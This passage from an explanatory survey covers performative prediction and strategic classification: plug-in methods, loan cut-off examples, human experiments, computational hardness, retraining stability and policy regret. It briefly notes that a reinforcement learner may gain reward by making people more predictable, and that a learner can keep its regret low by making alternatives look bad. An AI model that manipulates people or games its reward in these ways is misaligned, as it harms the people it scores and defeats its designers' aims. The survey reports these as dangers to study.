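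Now suppose the true probability is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ², but the forecaster still fits a straight line. Lin and Zrnic show that the estimated slope approaches the coefficient of θ plus three quarters of the coefficient of θ², which is 0.25 here. The plug-in forecast is then 0.75, with a risk of 0.219, while the optimal forecast is 1, with a risk of 0.2. Collecting more data does not remove this gap of 0.019. But the gap is well below the bound of 0.1, and the forecaster still does better than one who ignores the feedback.

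### Tests on simulated populations

Lin and Zrnic compared the plug-in method with derivative-free optimisation and with continual retraining that ignores the response. In their location-family experiment, the simulated data shifted in proportion to the model's five or ten parameters and, in some runs, also to their squares. The designer's response model left out the squares. The plug-in method's excess risk soon approached zero when the true response had no squared part. Otherwise it fell quickly, then stopped at a level that depended on how wrong the response model was. Derivative-free optimisation and performative gradient descent improved slowly, and retraining soon settled on a suboptimal model.

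The second experiment, on strategic regression, simulated 5,000 people who changed their features to raise their predicted scores. Each person incurred a penalty that grew as a power of the size of the change. The designer assumed the power was 2. The excess risk again approached zero when this was correct, but levelled off above zero when the true power was 2.5 or 3. Lin and Zrnic repeated this test with real credit records and the same simulated response, and found a similar pattern, although the plug-in method was more accurate than retraining by a smaller margin.

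In all these tests the designer's formula differed from the true one by a single term or exponent, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work for a designer who misunderstood the response more seriously. Lin and Zrnic acknowledge that their approach may be of limited use to someone who knows very little about the population. Trial and error could eventually overtake a wrong response model, whose error stops shrinking at some point however much data is available, but they doubt this would happen with a realistic amount of data. A more flexible response model, such as a neural network, could reduce the remaining error but would need more data. They also warn that a coarse response model may misrepresent some demographic groups and so treat them unfairly.

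In *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026) extend the plug-in method to several competing designers. If one bank tightens its lending criteria, for example, rejected applicants may turn to other banks, so each bank's data depend on its rivals' models as well as its own. Zhang and colleagues also show how to calculate confidence intervals for the plug-in model's parameters. These intervals are for the model that the designer would choose with unlimited data, so they may not contain the optimal model if the response model is wrong.

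### Populations that respond gradually

The methods so far assume that people respond fully before the designer measures the result. If people instead adjust over several rounds, the problem becomes a Markov decision process. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the state is the current data distribution, the action is the choice of model, and the reward depends on the model's loss. Reinforcement learning is a way to find, by trial and error, which actions produce the most reward over time. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect more specialised methods to be more efficient, because the designer sees the data as well as the reward.

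A later method by Izzo, Zou and Ying estimates how much a new model changes the data in the next round and how much of the earlier data's influence carries over. Suppose a new model shifts an average by 0.7 in the first round, and 30 percent of any shift carries over to the next. The long-run shift is then 0.7/(1 − 0.3) = 1, which the designer can calculate without waiting for the population to settle.

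These methods look for the one model that would do best if the designer kept it in place indefinitely. A reinforcement learner can also vary the model from round to round, and may learn to increase its reward by making people more predictable. A later section discusses this danger.

Time is a more basic obstacle. Traffic may adjust to a navigation app within hours, but borrowers may take years to adapt to a new scoring rule. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for designers who must rely on real deployments when people adapt this slowly. They also know of no study that has recorded a real population's distribution map by deploying a range of models. Such a study would cover only the models deployed.

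### Learning from old data or a trial group

A designer who understands the response well enough may not need to observe it. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, study designers who have only data from before deployment. A class of models is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, will very probably pick a model almost as good as the best in the class. They apply this definition to each model's performance on the data that deploying it would produce.

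In their main setting, a person has a probability p of belonging to class 1 before deployment. Afterwards the probability is

a₁p + a₂ if the model predicts class 1, and a₃p + a₄ if it does not.

For example, a pessimistic prognosis might cause stress that makes a patient's disease more likely to progress. With a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = 0.2, the prognosis would raise a 50 percent chance of progression to 60 percent. If the designer knows all four numbers, the old data are enough to estimate any model's performative risk. Every class that is PAC learnable in ordinary classification is then PAC learnable in this setting too.

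The result changes if the designer knows only a range for each number. Let w be the total width of the four ranges. Kirev and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, there is a population and a response within those ranges for which the excess risk is at least w/4 with probability at least one half. More old data can't narrow the ranges, because nobody in those data was responding to the new model. The designer needs other evidence, such as results from a trial deployment.

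Kirev and colleagues tested their method on synthetic, credit and income data with simulated responses. The method outperformed ordinary training by more as the response got stronger, and in some cases it reached 100 percent accuracy. In the strongest version of the prognosis example, every pessimistic prediction comes true, so a model can be perfectly accurate by giving every patient a bad prognosis. A model with low performative risk can therefore be bad for the people it makes predictions about.

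Designers often try a model on a small group before using it on everyone. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well the results generalize when both the trial group and the wider population respond to the model. They assume only that the response is continuous. In the worst case, the trial group behaves as predicted while everyone else does the reverse. Their example is a German employment agency that sends job seekers to training if a model predicts long-term unemployment. Using the agency's records, they calculate a limit on how much the model's error could differ between the trial group and the population. The limit rises as the agency sends more people to training, so the trial guarantees less when the predictions change people's lives more. The actual difference may be much smaller than the limit.

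### Separating the system's effect from outside change

External shift can distort the results of a trial deployment, for example if a recession begins just as a bank introduces a stricter model. Choosing each round's model at random, as in the plug-in method, gives some protection, because over many rounds outside events are unlikely to coincide with particular models.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, by Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, introduces a test for whether a system is changing its own data. The test divides cases into bands by the value of a feature and assigns each band a prediction, regardless of the truth about individual cases. After a fixed number of cases, it swaps the predictions. For instance, a lender could approve applicants in alternate income bands, then switch to the other bands. If applications repeatedly increased in whichever bands the lender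 was approving, the approvals would probably be the cause, because the effects of an outside cause such as a recession would not follow the switches.

In simulations, the test reliably detected strong responses, but it reliably detected weak ones only when the periods between swaps were long. When there was no self-induced shift, it raised a false alarm in 0 to 20 percent of runs, although Gower-Winter and colleagues set the significance threshold at 1 percent. Gradual outside change did little harm, but the test missed many real responses when sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps. In two real datasets with a simulated response, it detected all but the weakest effects almost every time. It failed on a set of credit card transactions in which only 0.172 percent of cases belonged to the rarer class.

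ADWIN, a common alternative that checks for any change in the incoming data, detected some weak responses better when it ran alongside a model that was causing the shift. But it cannot distinguish changes caused by the model from those caused by outside events. A detector that checks for rising error rates detected nothing, because the simulated responses were self-fulfilling and did not make the predictions less accurate.

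Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with a known self-induced shift to try their test on. Using the test in practice would also mean giving some people predictions that the designer expects to be wrong. A lender, for example, would have to turn down some applicants it expected to repay and approve some it expected to default. Limiting the test to a small share of cases would reduce the harm but would also make a response harder to detect, especially if the lender's usual model had already changed who applies.

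## People who respond in their own interest

Most people whom a model scores, like the loan applicants in earlier examples, respond in their own interest rather than randomly or to damage the model. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for such people. The designer predicts their response from what they want and how hard it is for them to change their data, instead of deploying a range of models to observe it. The prediction can be wrong if the designer misjudges either of these or if people make mistakes.

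### A rule, a response and a loan cut-off

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its usual form in *Strategic Classification*. In their opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school starts admitting children on that basis, parents can fill the attic with cheap books that nobody will read.

The designer moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives every possible set of features the value 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Each person then changes their features from x to whichever y gives the highest value of

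f(y) − c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is the cost of the change. This y is the person's best response. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a person facing rejection makes the cheapest change that wins acceptance if it costs less than 2, and otherwise does nothing. The designer wants the decision about the changed features to be the right one for the original features. Since the designer knows c, they can calculate how people would respond to any rule before publishing one.

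As in the earlier bank example, a lender who knows how much applicants can inflate their scores can offset this by raising the cut-off. Suppose the lender should approve everyone whose original score is 600 or more, and applicants can add up to 50 points without becoming more likely to repay. A cut-off of 650 then approves exactly the right people, although those who start between 600 and 649 have to make the effort to raise their scores to get a loan they already deserve.

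If applicants can really add only 20 points, the lender refuses deserving applicants with scores from 600 to 629. If they can add 80, undeserving applicants with scores from 570 to 599 pass. In both cases, the lender misjudges the reach by 30 points and so wrongly decides a 30-point band of applicants. A lender who doesn't know the reach could use Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's worst-case method to choose the cut-off.

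### Gaming and improvement

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld pointed out that the designer benefits when qualified people make the effort to pass. Lending is therefore usually not a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues consider zero-sum models a poor fit for this reason, and give the example of a good student getting into a good college.

In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) treat the loan applicant as one case among several. Applicants want a positive decision, attackers want a wrong one, and people who use a prediction as a service want a correct one. They call incentives aligned if some rule does at least as well on the data people have changed as the best rule would do on unchanged data. Incentives are aligned even in the loan example if the lender knows how far applicants can raise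 their scores, because a cut-off of 650 then works as well as 600 would if nobody changed anything. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) also covers populations whose members want different outcomes.

The lender can do even better if applicants' efforts make them more likely to repay. Researchers call this improvement, as opposed to gaming, which changes only the features. An applicant who moves a debt to an account the lender can't see is gaming, while one who pays it off may be improving.

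The right cut-off depends on which of the two is happening. If each point an applicant adds reflects a real gain in the ability to repay, the lender should leave the cut-off at 600. Applicants who start between 550 and 599 will then raise their scores to 600 and deserve their loans by the time they get them. They would have no reason to try if the cut-off were 650, because they couldn't reach it. Applicants can add up to 50 points whether or not the gains are real, so knowing how far they can move is not enough to choose the rule.

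Gaming and improvement also affect the data differently. After gaming, the people with a recorded score of 650 include some who used to score 600 and are no more likely to repay than before, so the relation between score and repayment, P(y | x), has changed. If a higher score reflects real improvement, that relation can stay the same while the scores rise.

Old records often can't show whether a change would be gaming or improvement. Punctual employees may be more productive, for example, but rewarding punctuality might not raise anyone's productivity. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that a designer who successfully rewards improvement must have solved a causal inference problem, which means finding out what causes the outcome and not just what predicts it. People's responses can help. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural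 Dynamics* (2020), the designer doesn't know at first which features affect the outcome and learns this from the changes people make. If people raise a feature and their outcomes don't improve, that feature was probably not a cause. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that such methods need assumptions about the causal structure, and that several work only for predicting a number, not for yes-or-no decisions.

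### Treating applicants as attackers

A lender who treated applicants as attackers would assume that they want the lender to make mistakes, and would expect a deserving applicant with a score of 620 to lower it to get refused. Suppose that applicants deserve a loan if their original score is at least 600, that they are spread evenly across the scores, and that they can move 50 points in either direction. Under the attacker assumption, a cut-off of 600 gets everyone from 550 to 649 wrong. Every other cut-off between 550 and 650 also gets a 100-point band wrong, so the lender has no reason to prefer 650. But if applicants just want loans, 650 causes no mistakes, while 600 wrongly lets in everyone from 550 to 599. A lender who assumed attackers might therefore choose 600 and make those mistakes, without being any safer against attackers than at 650.

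Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, measured how much accuracy an image-recognition network loses when it is trained for the worst case. In their setting, an opponent makes small changes to a picture so that the network mislabels it. The researchers trained one network to withstand an attacker who gains from any mistake. It labelled 79.8 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 93.1 percent for an ordinary network. Its accuracy averaged 69.9 percent against opponents who wanted one particular wrong label for each kind of picture. Training against the opponent's actual goal raised accuracy by about 6 to 10 percentage points.

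Rough knowledge of the opponents' goal also helped. In one test, the designer knew only that opponents wanted to pass animals off as vehicles or vehicles as animals. A network trained on that assumption was right 73.4 percent of the time against the worst such opponent, compared with 67.4 percent for the network trained against all attacks. But when the opponent gained from any mistake, the first network was right only 33.4 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent for the second. So assuming that people are self-interested is risky if some of them are hostile. The sizes of these gains and losses are a poor guide to lending, because the opponents were simulated and the data were pictures.

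### How rational are the responses?

If applicants were perfectly rational and fully informed, their behaviour would be easy to see in a lender's records. If they would raise their scores by up to 50 points to reach a cut-off of 650, nobody would have a score between 600 and 649, and many would have exactly 650. This cluster would remain even if raising a score were harder for some applicants than for others, because that would affect who raised their score, but everyone who did would still stop at 650.

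Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that real data often look different. FICO scores from 2003 show no jump at 620, then a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, although lenders may also have used other cut-offs and other information. The review site Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, and restaurants can post fake reviews, but the ratings show no significant jump at the rounding points. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did show a jump at the pass mark while teachers could adjust them, and the jump disappeared after grading reforms in 2012. The teachers knew the pass mark and had full control over the scores, which is rarely true of the people a model scores.

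The rational model also gives fragile results. In a setting with one feature and a cut-off, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no stable cut-off exists if some randomly chosen people never respond and everyone else responds perfectly. In the loan example, only people who had not responded would still have scores between 600 and 649. All of them deserve loans, so a lender who retrained on these data would lower the cut-off. Applicants who started below 600 could then reach it, and further retraining would raise the cut-off again.

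Assuming perfect rationality also tends to produce strict rules. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare it with other kinds of behaviour in which nobody goes to more trouble than approval is worth and lowering the cut-off never causes anyone to lose approval. Under mild assumptions, the optimal cut-off is highest when the population is perfectly rational, so the burden on qualified applicants is greatest too. A designer who assumes rationality is in effect preparing for the most gaming that people would find worthwhile. The lender can still make mistakes, because a cut-off of 650 excludes every deserving applicant who scores below 650 and doesn't respond.

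They propose instead that each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong version of the rule, with errors that average zero. Suppose again that loan applicants are spread evenly and can add up to 50 points. Each is equally likely to think the cut-off is 10 points lower than it is, exactly right, or 10 points higher. With a cut-off of 650, the lender refuses the third of applicants from 610 to 649 who aim too low. It also refuses two-thirds of those from 600 to 609, because a third aim too low and another third think the cut-off is out of reach and don't try. With a cut-off of 640, it refuses a third of those from 600 to 639 and wrongly approves a third of those from 590 to 599. The lender makes a sixth fewer mistakes with the lower cut-off, so it should be less strict than if everyone knew the rule perfectly.

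Smoothly distributed errors also spread out the people who would otherwise bunch at the cut-off. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that there is then a cut-off that is at least locally stable, even if some people never respond. The designer still has to know the costs and the typical size of the errors, but can estimate both by studying individuals, without deploying a rule.

### Experiments with people

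In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured how hard it is for people to change their behavior, using a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some digital lenders' apps do. In some weeks, the researchers paid them to change a single habit, for example by offering 3 shillings for each text message sent. Text messages were easier to change than calls, and outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th.

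In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for instance, that they had a high income. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the cost of changing a habit rises with the square of the change. If the reward rises in proportion to the predicted score, the best response to a rule with weights β is to move from x to

x + C⁻¹β,

where C is the matrix of costs. This is a location family like those in the previous section, with C⁻¹ in place of M. There is no crowd at a cut-off because every extra point pays. Measuring the costs is therefore another way to estimate the distribution map, and the designer can do it before deploying the final rule.

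When participants learned how the rule worked, the predictive performance of standard rules fell by an average of 23 percent. For rules that allowed for the measured costs, it fell by about 8 percent. This is better evidence than a simulation because real people with money at stake chose the responses. But some of the predictions were weak to begin with. A rule based on three phone habits explained about 2 percent of the variation in income, although a similar rule for overall phone activity explained 62 percent.

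The participants responded less precisely than the formula assumes. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that those who saw the weights tended to change their habits in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see the weights often did not even change in the right direction. A model of rational responses can thus improve a rule while predicting individuals' responses poorly, perhaps because it still identifies which features are easy to change.

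People do not always find their best response, even when they are given a full explanation. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 Americans to advise a relative who had 10 hours to prepare a college application. A chart showed how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application, such as the résumé and the cover letter. When the weights were about equal, 35 of 52 participants found the best way to divide the hours, but only 6 of 48 did when the weights were unequal. Most of the others gave too little time to the most important part. With four unequal parts, they gave it an average of 4.1 hours less than the ideal 8.

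These participants had nothing to gain from a good answer, so people applying for themselves might take more care. Still, the experiment shows that mistakes can be systematic, whereas the errors in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model average out to zero. Ebrahimi and colleagues also prove that such mistakes can help or harm the designer. They help if most of the people they keep from passing are unqualified, and harm if most are qualified. In one of their examples, a firm that knows about the mistakes and adjusts its rule still does worse than it would with rational applicants.

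Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, use prospect theory, an account of how people make choices under risk, to build several known biases into the response model. People who feel costs more strongly than gains may not try at all, even when trying would benefit them. A designer who expects them to try sets the cut-off too high (over-defence). People who overestimate a small chance of success, or are very afraid of rejection, may do more than a rational person would, so a cut-off set for rational people is too low (under-defence). These are the same two mistakes as in the loan example, where applicants could add 20 or 80 points instead of 50, but here they arise even if the lender knows the costs. Lv and colleagues report that their method performed well under a range of biases on synthetic and real datasets. A designer who uses it has to know how strong the biases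 are as well as what the changes cost.

### When a good rule is hard to compute

Even a designer who knows exactly how people will respond may struggle to find the best rule. The problem is easy for what Hardt and colleagues call separable costs. In the simplest case, each set of features x has its own price g(x), and a person who changes from x to y pays the difference:

c(x, y) = max{0, g(y) − g(x)}.

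In the school example, g is the price of the books in the house. Two families whose books cost the same can afford the same changes, so no published rule can accept one and reject the other. The designer only has to choose a cut-off t for g. Every family whose books originally cost more than t − 2 will pass, and an algorithm can test the relevant cut-offs on past examples and keep the most accurate one. This is fast even when the correct decisions follow a complicated pattern. The rule may still be inaccurate, since it can't separate deserving from undeserving families whose books cost the same.

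Hardt and colleagues tested this method on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. They deliberately gave the algorithm the wrong costs, then had simulated spammers respond according to the true ones. The algorithm did better than a standard support vector machine even with large errors in the costs and only a small amount of gaming. But the simulated spammers always made their best response, so the test doesn't show how well the algorithm works when people respond irrationally.

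Costs are often not separable. One student may find it easy to raise a maths grade and hard to write a better essay, while another finds the reverse. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The permitted gap from the best rule shrinks as the population grows, so the theorem doesn't exclude a fast method that gets within, say, one percentage point of the best rule.

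Even if a designer settles for a rule that no small change can improve, finding one can be hard, as Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*. They consider a finite list of possible applicants and a rule that accepts or rejects each one. A rule is locally optimal if reversing any single decision would not make it more accurate once people have responded. They prove that no algorithm can always find such a rule in polynomial time unless P = PLS. PLS is a class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve, and computer scientists presume that the hardest of them have no fast algorithm.

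The proof starts from one of those hardest problems. Given a network whose links have weights, the task is to divide the nodes into two groups so that moving any one node would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Anagnostides and colleagues turn each node into an undeserving applicant. For each link they add a deserving applicant, who can imitate the applicant at either end, and an undeserving one, who can imitate the deserving one. If the designer accepts the deserving applicant's features, the imitator gets in too. The designer can instead accept the features of a node's applicant, which the deserving applicant can then copy. With suitable numbers of each kind of applicant, a locally optimal rule solves the network problem, so a fast way to find such a rule would also solve that problem quickly.

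The theorem concerns the hardest cases and an exact local optimum. It does not apply to separable costs, and many real problems may be much easier than the ones in the proof. But it holds even if the designer knows the whole population, the costs and the correct decision for every person. In such cases, a more accurate model of the response would not make the rule easier to find.

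## Retraining without a model of the response

A designer can also skip modelling the response and just keep refitting the model to whatever data arrive. This takes no uncertainty set, no theory of what people want and no randomly chosen trial models. Perdomo and colleagues point out that organisations already retrain routinely to cope with shifts of every kind, whatever the cause. In its idealised form, which they call repeated risk minimisation, each new model is the one that does best on the data produced by the last:

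θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_t).

A stable model is one that this step leaves unchanged. The designer cares whether retraining ever reaches a stable model and whether that model is any good.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ρ = εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes. The strong convexity γ is the smallest upward curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, so a large γ means the loss has a sharp minimum.

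To see why this works, consider two models a distance of 1 apart. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their expected losses differ by at most εβ. If a curve bends upwards by at least γ everywhere, changing its slope by εβ moves its minimum by at most εβ/γ. One round of retraining therefore brings the two models to within ρ of each other. If one of them is the stable model, retraining doesn't move it, and the other model's distance from it is multiplied by at most ρ each round. With ρ = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth. With ρ = 0.99, the same reduction can take nearly 700 rounds.

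Retraining can fail if any of the assumptions does not hold. In the earlier example where the outcome always contradicts the forecast, the response jumps at one half, so it has no finite sensitivity. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 0 and 1. Each of these forecasts has the maximum loss of 1, while a constant forecast of one half would have a loss of 0.25.

A weak response alone does not guarantee that retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is proportional to yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. For fixed data, this loss is a straight line in θ, so the best model is at one end of the range. A positive θ produces a positive y, for which −1 is best, and −1 produces a negative y, for which 1 is best, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 however small ε is. A designer can add curvature by penalising large parameters,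 which lowers ρ, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a strong penalty may eliminate the meaningful solutions.

Later researchers extended the result to more practical training methods. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proves that a designer who takes one gradient step per deployment, instead of fully refitting the model, also reaches the stable model when ρ is below 1. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) shows that retraining can still converge under a slightly different assumption about the distribution map.

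### The retrained forecast for the coin

The responsive coin satisfies the condition easily. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so ρ is just the absolute value of μ, which is at most 0.5. After a forecast of θ the event has probability 0.5 + μθ, and that probability is the best forecast for the resulting data. Retraining therefore replaces θ with 0.5 + μθ, and it settles where the two are equal:

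θ = 0.5/(1 − μ).

With μ = 0.2, a forecaster who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.6, then 0.62, then 0.624, and settles at 0.625. The event then happens 62.5 percent of the time, as forecast, and the risk is 0.234. The optimal forecast of 0.667 has a risk of 0.233. Raising the forecast above 0.625 would make the event slightly more predictable, but the forecaster can't see this in the data because 0.625 is the best forecast for that data.

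The table compares the risks for several values of μ. The worst-case forecast is for a forecaster who believes μ lies between 0.1 and 0.3.

| Forecast | μ = −0.2 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the feedback (0.5) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Worst-case (0.5625) | 0.268 | 0.247 | 0.240 | 0.233 | 0.226 |
| Retrained, after settling | 0.243 | 0.247 | 0.234 | 0.204 | 0.139 |
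| Optimal | 0.243 | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.194 | 0.100 |

Retraining does well on this coin without any prior knowledge of μ, even its sign. It also needs little data. A forecaster who announces 0.5 a hundred times and then switches to the observed frequency will usually be within about 0.05 of 0.6, and has an average risk of about 0.237, compared with 0.30 for the plug-in forecaster's random trial forecasts. But the coin has only one parameter and responds weakly to the forecast. Even in this simple example, the gap between the retrained and the optimal forecast widens as the response gets stronger.

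### Mixing the models

For strong or abrupt responses, Farina and Perdomo look for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. The designer keeps a list of models and draws one at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

Any online learning algorithm with low external regret provably finds a stable mixture of models. External regret after T rounds, Regret(T), is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed model on the data that actually arrived. A mixture that gives equal weight to all T deployed models is stable to within Regret(T)/T on average. This holds for any distribution map, including a discontinuous one.

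The proof is short. Let θ′ be any competing model, and let z_t be the data point that arrived after the designer deployed θ_t. The mixture's expected disadvantage against θ′ is

(1/T) Σ [ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ′)] + (1/T) Σ V_t,

where V_t is the difference between the expected and the observed disadvantage in round t. The first sum is at most the regret. The designer chose θ_t before z_t was drawn from D(θ_t), so V_t is pure luck and has an average of zero, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Only Regret(T)/T remains. The argument never uses the form of D, because online algorithms keep their regret low even if Nature picks the data after seeing the model.

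Retraining has low regret if the designer fits each model to all past data instead of only the latest. In the flipping example, a forecaster who starts at 0 and then always announces the average of the past outcomes goes through 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. The forecasts approach 1/2 while the outcomes keep alternating. No single forecast is stable, but the mixture is nearly stable and also approaches the optimal forecast. For squared error on forecasts between 0 and 1, Farina and Perdomo's bound after T rounds is (log T + 1)/T, so after 1,000 rounds no fixed forecast could have beaten the mixture by more than about 0.008 per round on the same data.

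If the loss is convex but lacks strong curvature, the bound for gradient descent shrinks more slowly, at a rate of 1/√T. The theorem also covers several competing designers if each uses a low-regret algorithm. For finite data, *Performative Prediction* (2020) guaranteed convergence only when the number of observations grew exponentially with the number of features. The new bounds avoid this requirement.

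With a mixture, two people with identical records can get different predictions, which a school or a lender might find hard to defend. Farina and Perdomo argue that a mixture still makes sense for the schools in Wisconsin, since students respond to the prediction they receive rather than to the list it was drawn from.

### Why one stable model can be hard to find

The mixture also avoids a computational obstacle. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a single approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD problems always have a solution, but it may be hard to find. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and researchers think fast algorithms for them are unlikely. They include finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player of a game gains by changing strategy alone. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and data that shift in proportion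 to the model, as in the coin example but with many parameters.

Plain retraining works when ρ is below 1. Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast algorithm that also works when ρ exceeds 1 by a tiny margin, which depends on how precise the answer has to be. They show that beyond that margin, any method that learns about the response only by refitting the model needs exponentially many refits in the worst case.

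A single stable model has to be the best response to the data it induces. Such a model is a fixed point, which can be hard to find in many dimensions. In a mixture, only the average over the models has to do well against every fixed competitor, and a designer can improve that average step by step without finding a fixed point. Game theorists use the same method when they let low-regret algorithms play against each other and accept an equilibrium in which the players' moves are correlated, because a Nash equilibrium may be too hard to find.

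Averaging can take many deployments. With gradient descent and its 1/√T bound, making the mixture ten times closer to stable takes a hundred times as many. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo observe that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their new algorithm repeatedly cuts away about half of the remaining solution space and needs roughly d·log(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε is here the permitted error. Going from an error of 0.01 to 0.001 takes only about one and a half times as many deployments. They also prove that, when high accuracy is required, no algorithm can do much better against every distribution map.

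When ρ is at most 1, the designer can replace the mixture with a single model. Farina and Perdomo prove that averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a model that is itself stable, even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining may never converge.

### Stable is not the same as good

None of these results promises a low performative risk, because a stable model or mixture need not be optimal.

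Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the response is weak. The distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most

2Lε/γ,

where L again limits how fast the loss changes as the data move. For the coin with μ = 0.2, this bound is 0.2 and the real distance is 0.042.

When the response is stronger, the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021, *Outside the Echo Chamber*). In the paper's example, this happens whenever ρ is above one half. Retraining converges as long as ρ is below 1, so when ρ is between one half and 1, it converges to the worst model.

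For example, suppose a news site decides how much space θ, from 0 to 1, to give to local news. The space costs θ²/2 and earns zθ, where z is readers' interest, so the loss is θ²/2 − zθ. For any given level of interest, the best amount of space is θ = z. But interest grows with coverage, with z = 0.8θ. A site that starts with θ = 1 measures an interest of 0.8 and cuts the space to 0.8. Interest then falls to 0.64, the site cuts again, and after ten rounds the space is down to about 0.11. Each cut is correct for the interest just measured, but local news and its earnings both approach zero, while keeping θ at 1 would have earned 0.3 per round. Here ρ is 0.8, and the bound on the distance is 1.6, which is more than the whole range of θ, so it offers no protection.

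Farina and Perdomo leave open which kinds of response would make stable models optimal. Their theorem can't distinguish these responses from others because it holds for every distribution map, including those where the stable model is the worst.

### External regret and policy regret

The difference between stability and optimality is also a difference between two kinds of regret. External regret keeps the data fixed:

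Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(z_t; θ).

Policy regret replaces the data as well. Let z_t(θ) be the data that would have arrived in round t if the designer had used θ from the start. Policy regret is the expected value of the designer's total loss, minus the lowest expected total loss that any fixed model would have had on its own data:

E[Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t)] − min over θ of E[Σ ℓ(z_t(θ); θ)].

If people respond only to the current model, the last sum is T times the performative risk of θ, so low policy regret means doing nearly as well as the optimal model. Once the news site has dropped local news, no readers are interested in it, and giving it any space would not have earned more. The site's external regret therefore stops growing, but its policy regret grows by 0.3 every round.

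Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced the term. They point out that a learner can keep its standard regret low in two ways: by doing well, or by making the alternatives look bad. If some choice always provokes a response that makes every option equally terrible in the next round, a learner that keeps making this choice has almost no regret. It has learned nothing about which choices are good. (Their standard measure leaves out only the delayed response to an alternative. External regret on the data that arrived leaves out the immediate response too.)

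They then prove that for any learner, some responder makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The responder picks a choice y that the learner has some nonzero probability p of making in the first round. If the learner makes that choice, the loss is 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does, and otherwise it is 0. The learner's expected loss is then about p per round, while a learner that always made some other choice would have lost nothing.

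For example, a community might never apply to a lender again after the lender's first model treats it badly. The lender can't find out that this will happen until it is too late, and no later model can repair the damage. Standard regret is zero throughout, because every model would have done equally badly in each later round.

The proof depends on a responder that never forgets. If the loss depends only on the current choice and the previous m, Arora and colleagues can convert any bandit algorithm with low standard regret into one with low policy regret. The new algorithm divides the rounds into batches of length τ, keeps the same choice throughout each batch, and passes only the average loss of the batch to the original algorithm. Earlier choices can affect at most the first m rounds of a batch. In the remaining rounds the responder behaves as if the learner had always made the current choice,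 which is exactly what policy regret asks about. If R(J) limits the original algorithm's regret over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the effect of earlier choices but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For a typical bandit algorithm, whose regret over T rounds grows like √T, the best batch length is proportional to T^(1/3), and policy regret then grows like T^(2/3). Halving the average policy regret therefore takes eight times as many rounds, while halving the original algorithm's average standard regret takes four times as many.

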